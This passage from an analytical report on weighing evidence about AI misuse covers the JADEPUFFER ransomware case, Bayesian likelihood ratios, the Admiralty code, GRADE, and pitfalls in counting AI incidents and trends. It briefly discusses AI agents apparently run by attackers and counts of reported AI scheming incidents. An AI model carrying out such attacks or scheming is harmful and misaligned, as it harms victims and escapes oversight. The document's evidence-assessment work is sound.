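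The natural comparison for JADEPUFFER is older attacks on the same kind of database. Clark mentions ransom campaigns that reused one contact address across thousands of victims, and these presumably ran on fixed scripts. In early July, Sysdig knew of only one JADEPUFFER victim, and the operator probably earned nothing. Neither the number of victims nor the income shows any sign of uplift from AI.

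The AI may still have provided uplift in skill. Clark told CyberScoop that the skill needed to run a ransomware operation had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". Whether that is true of this case depends on what the operator could have done alone, which Sysdig doesn't know. If Walton is right that the operator was an amateur, the uplift was probably large, because an amateur could not have written those 600 commands. That would make the AI's contribution more worrying, although Walton meant the operator's inexperience as a reason for calm. But the mistakes he cites may have been the model's, which would make them weak evidence about the operator.

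The attacker's return in July gives some further evidence. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the attacker targeted the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program that could encrypt about 180 types of file and kept the key in a form the operator could recover. Clark thinks it was the same operator, mainly because the contact address matched, but Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it. The attack was also launched from the same server as before, which is harder to fake.

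If AI wrote the new program, it gave the operator considerably more uplift than the first attack suggested. If the operator wrote or bought the program, the operator depended less on AI than Walton assumed. Clark treats the program's built-in help text as typical of AI agents, but human programmers routinely write help text for such tools.

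## Weighting the evidence and recording the grade

An editor has several pieces of evidence that an AI agent ran the JADEPUFFER attack, but they differ in strength and all come from Sysdig. The editor has to decide how far to believe the claim and record the decision so that others can follow its reasoning and revise it.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8). For a report,

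$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report appears if the claim is true})}{P(\text{report appears if the claim is false})}.$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

A reporter's interest matters mainly because it affects how likely the report would be if its claim were false. A company that sells protection against AI-written malware has a reason to announce that it has found some, even on thin evidence. When the claim is false, the company is therefore more likely to report it than someone with nothing to sell. The company doesn't have to lie, since its analysts may mistake a human programmer's tidy code for a model's.

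Admissions against interest, by contrast, can be strong evidence even though companies seldom make them. Suppose an AI company would report an embarrassing failure 20% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it hadn't. The report would then be 20 times as likely if the failure had happened as if it hadn't.

### A worked example

Suppose someone claims that the gang behind a break-in at a hospital used an AI model to write its malware. All the numbers here are invented. The editor starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true, based on a rough idea of how often such gangs use AI to write malware.

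| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report from someone with nothing to gain | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 83% |
| Instead, a report from a company that sells AI-malware detection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| The company's report, then two articles that only repeat it | – | – | 1 for each article | 43% |
| The company's report, then an outside laboratory finds saved prompts in the malware | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 92% |
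| The company's report, then a refusal to share the malware, with no reason given | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 28% |

The company is more likely than the disinterested reporter to publish a true finding (a probability of 0.9 compared with 0.6), but it is also ten times as likely to publish a false one. Its report still roughly doubles the probability that the claim is true.

The two articles have a ratio of 1 because journalists who don't examine the malware would repeat the story just as readily if it were false. An editor who mistook the report and the two articles for three independent findings would multiply the odds by 3 three times and reach 87%, which is higher than the figure for the disinterested report, even though nobody had examined the malware again.

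If the laboratory found nothing, the probability would fall from 43% to 14%, because the chance of that result is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. Withholding the malware counts less heavily against the claim, because honest companies do it too. If the company had said the police asked it to wait, and the police had confirmed this, the ratio would be close to 1.

### Which numbers matter

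Changing one number at a time shows which guesses deserve the most care:

| Change | After the company's report | After the laboratory's finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 92% |
| Start at 5% instead of 20% | 14% | 72% |
| Start at 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Company would report a false claim with a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 69% | 97% |
| Company would report a false claim with a chance of 0.6 | 27% | 86% |
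| Company would report a true claim with a chance of 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 33% | 89% |
| Laboratory would find prompts with a chance of 0.2 instead of 0.05 if the claim were false | 43% | 75% |
| Laboratory would find prompts with a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.8 if the claim were true | 43% | 88% |

Before the laboratory examines the malware, the result ranges from 27% if the editor judges the company very unreliable to 69% if fairly careful. After the laboratory's finding, the same judgements give 86% and 97%. For someone who can get hold of the malware, having it examined is a better use of time than assessing the company's motives, which hardly matter by then.

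By then, the starting probability and how easily a false claim could pass the test matter more. For instance, the laboratory might mistake prompts stolen from the hospital's AI tools for the hackers' own. Some readers made a similar mistake in the JADEPUFFER case when they took the AI keys the agent was looking for as signs of the models it used.

### Dependence between reports

Many reports are only partly independent of earlier ones. If a second security company reads the first one's report and then finds similar code in its own files, it has made its own observation, but it knew what it was expected to find. The editor should ask how likely the second report is given that the first exists. If that likelihood is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 43% to 53%. With the ratio of 3 for a fully independent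 report, it would have risen to 69%.

Reporters who have never been in contact can also make the same false claim because they want the same thing. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services should use human informants, gives the example of Iraqi opposition groups, many of which told Western governments before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The groups all wanted the invasion, so they were likely to agree whether or not the weapons existed.

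The calculation can account for a shared interest like this. Suppose each of two vendors has a 0.55 chance of reporting a false claim when the market for AI security is booming and a 0.05 chance when it isn't, and that each state is equally likely. The average is 0.3, as before. But the chance that both vendors report the same false claim is the average of 0.55² and 0.05², which is about 0.15, rather than 0.3², which is 0.09. Their two reports together bring the probability to 57% instead of 69%.

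Agreement between rivals is also more valuable, because a common interest is less likely to explain it. An example would be Moonshot confirming part of Anthropic's account of how Moonshot had copied Claude.

The kind of detail on which two reports agree also matters. In the essay's example, someone asks two people who don't know a seven-digit code to guess it, and both give the same number. The chance of that happening by luck is one in ten million, so something else must explain the match, even though neither person is reliable. The explanation could be the code itself or something ordinary, such as a well-known taxi company's phone number. Coincidence also can't explain the indicators that ReliaQuest's and Microsoft's reports on the hotel attacks share, and Microsoft's additional evidence makes it unlikely that the whole list was copied.

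Detail from a single source deserves less trust than it tends to get. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave German intelligence an elaborate description of mobile weapons laboratories. According to the essay, German and American services believed him partly because of that detail, although no independent witness supported his stories. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so the detailed story can't be more probable than the bare claim that Iraq had such weapons. Details in an interested party's report are useful mainly because other people can check them. A list of file fingerprints is therefore more useful than a vivid account of what the hackers were thinking, because checking the list can expose a false report.

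### The Admiralty code

Few editors will estimate likelihood ratios for every claim, so a simpler scheme is attractive. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War and NATO later adopted, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
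| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The detection company's report might be graded C3. If the laboratory then found prompts in the malware, the grade would rise to C1. The code is useful mainly because an editor can use it to accept a report while still distrusting its source.

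It is less clear how much a C3 report should change anyone's mind. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course to turn the ratings into probabilities. On average, they gave a report from a "fairly reliable" source a 57% chance of being true, but individual answers ranged from 40% to 80%. Answers for "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70% to 100%. The captains agreed closely on how to rank the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. The code therefore seems adequate for ranking reports, but a poor guide to how probable a claim is.

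Samet also found that the captains relied mostly on the number, giving A5 an average of 38% and E1 75%. A wrong "1" is therefore a serious mistake. If an editor treats the two copied articles as confirmation, the detection company's report goes from C3 to C1, and the captains' average estimate for those grades rises from 60% to 87%.

People also don't keep the two ratings separate, although the instructions require it. In an army field exercise that Samet describes, fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a matching pair such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. In a follow-up study, officers' information ratings differed from the instructors' answer about half the time.

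Judging a source by its record can also mislead. OpenCTI, a software platform for managing information about cyber threats, separates source reliability from confidence in the information, and according to its documentation, organisations often set reliability for a source as a whole. Even if an AI company has published hundreds of accurate server addresses, that is little reason to believe its estimate of how much work its model did. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary can exploit such records by supplying many true but trivial reports before one important lie.

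### GRADE

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of research as high, moderate, low or very low. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lists five factors they consider: the risk of bias, how precise the estimates are, whether the studies agree, how directly they answer the question, and whether unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

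Two practices from systematic reviews would suit AI misuse reports well. Reviewers have to consider missing reports as well as the ones they have. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that they also rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so a drug trial can provide strong evidence about pain but weak evidence about survival. An editor could rate the claim that a gang used AI separately from the claim that AI made the attack worse.

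The detection company's report would probably get a "very low certainty" rating under GRADE. It comes from one interested source, and nobody knows how many similar cases the company examined and left out. The rating means that the evidence leaves the claim very uncertain, not that the claim is probably false. An editor who borrowed the label would have to explain this, because many readers will take it as a polite rejection of the report.

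Trained reviewers don't always agree on these ratings. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers separately applied GRADE to three large reviews of medical research. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In one of the reviews, kappa was 0.84 for consistency across studies, but 0.18 for precision and 0.44 for overall quality.

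*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) is more favourable. Its participants rated the same 16 outcomes twice, first by general impression and then with GRADE. Several of its authors, including Gordon Guyatt and Holger Schünemann, helped to develop GRADE, so they had an interest in this result. That is a reason to examine the method. The design is sensible, but agreement between individual raters was only moderate. Editors of an AI incident database who have less training and messier evidence should expect lower agreement.

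### Completeness scores

Drug regulators also score individual reports by how much information they contain. Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026), in *Vigi4Eudra-score*, describe vigiGrade, the score used in the World Health Organization's VigiBase. Every report starts at 1, and each missing item reduces the score by a fixed percentage:

| Missing item | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Time between taking the drug and the reaction | 50% |
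| Reason for taking the drug; outcome; patient's sex; patient's age | 30% each |
| Dose; country; reporter's profession; type of report; written description | 10% each |

The reductions multiply, so a report missing both the patient's age and the dose scores 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. A report with none of the ten items scores 0.07. A report that scores 0.8 or more counts as well documented. Only 13% of 3.3 million VigiBase reports from 2007 to 2012 reached that level, according to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*.

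A similar score would favor the detection company. Its report gives the date, the victim, the malware and the damage, so it might score close to 1. The father in the cloned-voice scam has no reason to invent the call, but he would score badly because he has no recording and doesn't know what software the caller used. The vigiGrade score doesn't account for whether the reporter has an interest. A law firm's report loses 10% if it leaves out who filed it, but it isn't marked down for coming from a law firm. The score also depends on whether the report includes a written description, but not on what the description contains.

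This approach is consistent because software can calculate the score and will always give the same answer for the same data. Christ and colleagues built a version for the European database and compared it with VigiBase's own scores for about 14,500 reports. The scores differed by 0.3 or more for around one report in twenty. They differed by that much from people's assessments for about one in five of 94 reports, probably in part because the people also used information in the written descriptions. The reliability of the score does not indicate whether the reports are true. An AI incident database could use such a score to decide which reports have enough detail to investigate, but the score should not affect the grade.

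### A grade for each claim

A workable scheme for AI misuse would take separate grades for separate claims from GRADE and define its words with numbers, which the Admiralty code doesn't do. For example:

- **Well supported:** above 90%
- **Probable:** 65 to 90%
- **Unresolved:** 35 to 65%, or a plausible range that runs from below 35% to above 65%
- **Doubtful:** below 35%

The boundaries are arbitrary, but everyone can see where they are. The detection company's claim would be unresolved at 43%, well supported after the laboratory's finding, and doubtful after an unexplained refusal. Leaving a claim unresolved has a precedent in Mengesha and colleagues' method for estimating harm, in which analysts abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues treat an abstention as a finding in its own right.

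Grading a whole report by its most uncertain claim isn't cautious enough when the report makes many claims, because it may well contain an error even if each claim is probable. A database should therefore avoid giving an incident a single overall grade.

This is how part of a record for GTG-20006, the hackers behind the hotel attacks, might look:

| Claim | Originating source and interest | Checks | Grade |
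|---|---|---|---|
| The hackers redirected hotel guests' traffic | ReliaQuest and Microsoft, which both sell security products | The two lists share seven indicators, and Microsoft has five more | Well supported |
| They belonged to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | ReliaQuest saw similarities to another Russian group; Microsoft explained its reasoning | Probable |
| They used AI | Anthropic, which sells the AI model and held the account records | Microsoft agrees, but may have relied on Anthropic or OpenAI | Probable |
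| They stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Anthropic | No public confirmation from the victim; unclear whether the number came from Claude | Unresolved |

Another editor could reasonably choose different grades. Because the reasons are visible, the two editors could tell whether they disagree about Microsoft's independence or about Anthropic's reliability. Ideally, two or three editors would grade each important claim without seeing one another's answers, and the database would publish any disagreement.

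### What the databases publish now

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor publish some of this information already:

| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Originating source | Links to reports; editors' notes sometimes identify it | A list of articles |
| Reporter's interest | No standard field | No standard field |
| Grade for each claim | Words such as "reportedly"; an optional label for some technical facts | One label for the whole event: incident or hazard |
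| Checks made | Quotations and reasons for some entries | A machine-written reason for the label |
| Version history | Downloadable copies of the database from different dates | None shown on the entry discussed below |
| Corrections | Editors may reword, reclassify or remove an entry | None shown on the entry discussed below |

Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, acknowledge that its core editing method doesn't explicitly address uncertainty. The optional label comes from a separate classification, Goals, Methods and Failures, in which annotators mark technical facts as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting quotation and their reasoning. This classification would be a good model for the whole database, but it covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents when they wrote. It also concerns technical failures, so it fits poorly when a deepfake tool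 has worked as its user wanted.

The OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* shows why the missing fields matter. Its machine-written summary states that ransomware incidents doubled in the year to July 2026 and that the use of generative AI tools increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. It doesn't identify who counted the attacks, so a reader can't tell whether the figure came from the police or a company selling ransomware protection. The explanation for the label treats the attacks as harm linked to AI. Employees who paste confidential files into a chatbot may well cause leaks, but that isn't evidence that AI had any part in the ransomware. Grading the two claims separately would have made someone notice the difference.

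The Agent Incident Registry comes closer to what is needed. Kumar and colleagues require a source and a word-for-word quotation for each record, mark unknown facts as unknown, and exclude 52 leads without a retrievable source from the statistics. They rate their confidence in each record as high or medium, and 457 of the 487 records are rated high. A high rating doesn't mean that anyone has independently confirmed the claim, though many readers will assume it does. A record can drop to medium because the curators had to rely on a second-hand report, and Kumar and colleagues state that their requirements don't amount to independent proof. A claim could thus be rated "high confidence" on the basis of a vendor's own announcement, even if nobody else has checked it.

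Recording doubt lets researchers show how much it affects their results. The registry flags 113 records in which it is debatable whether the AI agent itself acted. With these flags, Kumar and colleagues could calculate that between 27% and 42% of the records in which an agent acted involved actual harm, depending on how the debatable cases are classified. Without the flags, they could have published only a single figure of 33%.

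Version history would be easy to add and would prevent several errors described earlier. Each change of grade should have a date, a reason and a link to the new evidence, and the old grade should stay visible. Readers could then check a policy paper that cited a claim in August against what the database showed that month. As with PromptLock, corrections also need to reach every record that relies on the same original source.

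### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Nobody has measured how often security vendors publish false claims about AI-written malware, so the 0.3 in the worked example is a guess, and the result of 43% looks more exact than it is. *From Unreliable Sources* traces a version of this complaint to a 1975 CIA handbook. Readers may also quote the result and forget the guesses behind it, as they might with the 80.83% in the paper on AI-driven ransomware.

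Using ranges shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the editor is confident only that the starting probability is between 10% and 30%, and that the company's chance of reporting a false claim is between 0.15 and 0.6. With the report alone, the probability that the claim is true is between 14% and 72%, which is unresolved under any sensible scheme. If the laboratory's finding has a likelihood ratio between 8 and 32, the range becomes 57% to 99%. That range is still wide, but the claim is more likely true than false throughout it. The essay similarly argues that exact figures are unnecessary for independent witnesses when the competing explanations are far enough apart.

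Words don't avoid the problem either, since Samet's captains read the same phrases so differently. Eighteen of them wanted a single replacement scale to use both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. For a public database, a word with a published range seems the best compromise. The detailed calculation belongs in the editor's notes, where it can show which guess the grade depends on.

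### The objection that it is an attack on the person

If Anthropic argues that AI companies should verify their users, the argument is as good or bad as it would be from anyone else, and rejecting it because of its source would be a fallacy. But when Anthropic testifies to what it saw in records that nobody else can open, readers can judge only its access, competence and honesty, and its interest is relevant to its honesty. Once the evidence is public, the interest mostly stops mattering, as it did when the laboratory examined the malware.

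The arithmetic also limits how far an editor can discount a source. An interested party's report has a likelihood ratio above 1 as long as the party is more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. If the party would make the claim either way, as Russia would deny a hacking campaign whether or not it had run one, the ratio is 1 and the statement is not evidence for or against the claim. A critic who treats Anthropic's commercial motive as a sign that the GTG-1002 break-ins never happened is assigning a ratio below 1 without justification.

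The objection is stronger against a permanent rating of a whole organisation, because a company rated D would carry that grade into every later dispute, even those where it had nothing to gain. Editors should therefore record interest separately for each claim, in neutral terms, with a link to the evidence of that interest. They should do the same for critics and the accused, and a reporter who thinks its interest has been described wrongly should be able to have a reply added to the record.

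## Counting incidents and reading trends

The total number of incidents in a database can be misleading even if every claim is graded correctly. The database includes only the events that someone noticed and reported, and that share of all events can change from year to year.

### What a rise in reports can mean

As with drug reports, the expected number of AI misuse reports is exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity. In an invented example, reports of cloned-voice scams rise from 100 one year to 300 the next. Meanwhile, scammers double their use of cloned voices, and victims become half as likely again to report a loss. These two changes account for the whole increase, because 2 × 1.5 = 3:

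| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a cloned voice | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of calls in which someone pays | 10% | 10% |
| Victims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of victims who report it | 10% | 15% |
| Reports | 100 | 300 |

The harm rate hasn't changed, although twice as many people lost money. We can't tell from the reports alone whether this is what happened or whether scammers made the same 10,000 calls that year and three times as many calls succeeded.

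### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework that starts with a precise *monitoring question*, which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and what period to cover. For the cloned-voice scam, the question might be "Among US adults who receive a call with a cloned voice, how many send money per calendar year?"

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

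1. **Direct measurement**, such as the crash reports that makers of driverless cars must file with the US government.
2. **A combination of partial sources**, such as a survey of scam victims and a census.
3. **Expert judgement**, if no public figures support even a rough estimate.
4. **Abstention**, if the experts can't agree or their plausible range is too wide.

The result is only as certain as the weakest estimate behind it. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the direction of the two trends determines the category:

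| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues handle a flat harm rate inconsistently. The invented scam example would be "mitigating" under their written definition, because exposure rose and the harm rate didn't, but the software that calculates their probabilities would label it unclassifiable. The software's label is better, since "mitigating" suggests that safeguards are working, and nothing in the example got safer.

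Scammers don't disclose how many cloned-voice calls they make, but Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating the number of people attacked, even crudely. The number of people scammers could reach is a poor substitute because it hardly changes. About 96% of US adults use the internet, a share that has barely moved since 2023. If an analyst divides by that number, any increase in victims looks like an increase in the harm rate, even if scammers only made more calls.

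### How a few entries can dominate a total

Their main example, on chatbots and self-harm, shows how much a trend can depend on what one counts:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| All instances of harm in matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
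| Estimated share of relevant conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The jump in the second row comes almost entirely from the two bundled entries mentioned earlier, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI. If OpenAI had published its figures a year earlier, much of the jump would have moved to 2024, and if it had published nothing, much of it would have vanished. What happened to users would have been the same either way. The figures also covered users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, not harmful replies.

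The database should not have produced a trend under the researchers' own rule. Their software is supposed to report no trend if either period has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two.

The estimates in the last two rows are more useful, but they also depend on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied their estimate of the number of relevant conversations by the share of undesirable replies, which they derived from OpenAI's figures for its own models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore an interested party's account of its own improvement, extended to its competitors. The researchers classify the trend as mitigating with a probability of 58.6%, which they based on rough guesses about the error in each estimate, without separately accounting for OpenAI's interest.

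### Whether recorded incidents are a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues describe incident databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, reasoning that real harm can't be less than what is on record. This is guaranteed only if every entry describes a real event, no two entries describe the same one, and every event is of the kind being counted. Otherwise, the total is a lower bound only if the database misses more real events than it has wrong entries. That is likely for cloned-voice scams, which many victims never report. It is much less certain for rare events such as ransomware run by an AI agent, where one mistaken entry like PromptLock could double the count.

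An incident count can consist mostly of reports that investigators can't use. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. It counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI business filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained no information that investigators could act on.

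Stanford CIS, an internet-law research centre, explains that Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 all concerned known images of real victims, which Amazon had detected by scanning data for training its models. Amazon stated that none of the reported material was AI-generated. NCMEC likewise describes the full year's 1.1 million reports as detections in training data. The reports aren't evidence that anyone used AI to commit the terrible crimes recorded in the images. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), child-safety officials said that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could make it harder to find the perpetrators.

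Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* notes that more than 12,000 of these also concerned material found in training data. Over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file. Real misuse may far exceed these counts, but an analyst who used 1.5 million as a minimum would be including more than a million reports that don't describe misuse.

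Such an error would affect Mengesha and colleagues' method, because their software discards any estimate of harm below the recorded minimum. If that minimum is above the true figure, the software discards the correct estimate. This made little difference in the self-harm example, where even the highest database count was far below the estimate of four million.

An editor can calculate a safer minimum from the grades of individual claims. Suppose a database has 200 records of AI-assisted fraud, each with an 80% chance of being a real, separate case of misuse. The expected number of real cases is 160, and if errors in different records are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least 150. But if 60 of the records rely on one vendor's detection tool, a fault in that tool could make all 60 wrong. The editor should also calculate the minimum without those 60 records, which is about 104.

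Two minimum counts don't establish a trend, even if both are correct. If at least 50 frauds happened in one year and at least 150 in the next, the real number could still have fallen from 5,000 to 3,000.

### Banned accounts and other company figures

The number of account bans an AI company publishes depends as much on how many abusers it catches as on how many there are. If 10,000 accounts are abusive and the company finds 10% of them, it bans 1,000. If there are just as many abusive accounts the next year but better detection finds 30% of them, it bans 3,000. Bans have tripled with no increase in abuse.

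*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, discusses this problem and several others. Companies may change what they count as a violation. Their figures also combine harm that may have occurred with harm they prevented, since a company may ban an account before its owner has hurt anyone. Several user complaints may be about the same content.

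One unusual decision can also dominate a year's figures. In 2024, OpenAI removed a feature that let search engines find shared conversations, and deleted the existing links in bulk. These deletions made up more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative and reported under European rules for that year. Trout and colleagues left out the deletions, which had little to do with misuse and would have made the 2024 total more than five times as high.

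A ban also applies to an account rather than a person. If Anthropic banned all of the roughly 24,000 accounts in its February 2026 allegations of model copying, its ban total would rise by that number, even though the activity might reasonably count as three campaigns.

Ban figures are still useful for showing that a company enforces its rules, and a sudden change in them is worth asking about. To estimate how common misuse is, a company could have reviewers check a random sample of accounts each year against the same criteria. The share of abusive accounts in that sample wouldn't depend on the quality of the company's automatic detection, although reviewers would still miss abuse that looks innocent.

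### Stable and changing biases

A bias that stays the same cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, so the researchers multiply the complaints by about 20. This gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The increase is about half with or without the multiplier.

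This no longer holds if the share of victims who complain changes. If 4% complained in 2024 and 6% in 2025, there were about 1.05 million victims in 2024 and 1.03 million in 2025, so the fraud didn't grow. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so they can't show whether that share changed between 2024 and 2025. It is also unclear how many of these frauds involved AI. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a separate section on AI. It linked about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints to AI, but there is no comparable figure for 2024.

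A change in who contributes data can reverse a trend. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Verizon's annual collection of data breaches, the number of breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while the number across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and a changing set of contributors. In both editions, most of the sector's breaches were at companies of unknown size, so a small change in how contributors recorded size could also have caused the fall.

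Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data on scheming allow a correction for changes in reporting based on the amount of public discussion, but the result depends on the benchmark. Incidents rose 2.9-fold after allowing for the growth in posts about scheming. The researchers also counted negative posts about AI in general, which rose only 1.3-fold, and dividing by that figure instead leaves an increase of about 3.8-fold. Neither benchmark directly measures how willing people are to report, so the gap between the two results is a reminder that the correction is uncertain.

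### Recalculating a trend by type of reporter

A change in reporting often affects one type of reporter more than others, as publicity and lawsuits do with reports about drugs. An analyst can look for this by grouping incidents by the type of reporter who first observed them and calculating a separate trend for each type. The analyst can also recalculate the total leaving out one type at a time, and again leaving out the largest single reporter.

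Reports to NCMEC connected with generative AI rose about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the increase was about sixfold, assuming that Amazon filed few of the 2024 reports. That is still large, but it could reflect more misuse, better detection or reporters ticking the "generative AI" box more often.

Trout and colleagues' data can also be split by who reported the incidents. To test whether incidents were growing faster than AI use, they compared an index of use with an incident index that averaged four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80% in total.

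Three of their separate comparisons give a less uniform picture:

| Reporter | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per unit of use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| News media and database contributors, 2023–2025 | About 2-fold | 25-fold (business spending on AI models) | 8.7% of the starting level |
| Litigants, 2023–2025 | About 3-fold | 25-fold (the same measure) | 12.1% |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold (ChatGPT messages) | 87.5% |

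The OpenAI row shows a much smaller fall, though it isn't strictly comparable because it covers only one year and uses a different measure of use. Perhaps OpenAI got better at detecting violations while the news media lost interest in routine ones. If so, the first row exaggerates the improvement and the last row understates it.

Trout and colleagues tested their result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 recalculations. Most of the recalculations share most of their data, so they don't count as 44 separate confirmations. In the one exception, which leaves only company disclosures, the ratio rises sharply. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the 2023 data, which is plausible because OpenAI's European figures and Anthropic's ban figures both start later. But with those gaps, the company disclosures can't confirm the decline either.

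They also argue that counting prevented harms makes their result conservative, because it inflates the number of incidents. That follows only if prevented harms grew faster than actual ones. If prevented harms made up half of the total every year, counting them would double each year's total without changing the growth rate.

The study also comes from interested parties. Its lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, which benefits if insurers see AI as a manageable risk, and its other authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The study acknowledges weaknesses in its index, including that three annual figures can't establish a statistically significant trend. The index also combines misuse with failures, so it can't show whether misuse itself became rarer.

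### Testing reports as they arrive

An organisation that collects reports continuously may want to look for a pattern before the end of the year. But if it runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and it will eventually raise one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the organisation tests.

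The method tests whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the population that could have reported. Suppose a bank takes reports of cloned-voice scams, and 10% of its customers are over 70. The bank decides to raise an alarm if it becomes clear that these customers account for more than 20% of reports, which is twice their share of all customers.

One version of the test works like a series of bets against the assumption that the true share is 20% or less. The bank starts with an imaginary dollar. With a moderate bet, each report from a customer over 70 multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the true share is exactly 20%, the expected multiplier is

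$$0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1,$$

so the money isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches $10 is then at most 10%. If the bank tests 29 groups at once, it raises the threshold to $290 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. If half of all reports in fact come from customers over 70, the money will reach $290 after about 50 reports. The real method also adjusts the size of the bets as it learns.

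Dai and colleagues tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, the betting version identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and they acknowledge that a regulator would have needed early case studies to identify it. American health agencies already use a related approach in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which Gailmard and colleagues cite as evidence that continuous testing detects problems faster.

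An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that it suffers more harm, the bank needs an assumption about who reports. If customers over 70 make up at least $\beta$ times their share of the population, and the number of reports per real scam is at most $b$ times the average for them, then

$$\text{relative risk} \geq \frac{\beta}{b}.$$

In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 1.75 and $b$ is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times as often as average. If the group could be twice as likely as average to report harm ($b = 2$), the minimum falls to 0.875, and the alarm no longer shows that the group's risk is above average.

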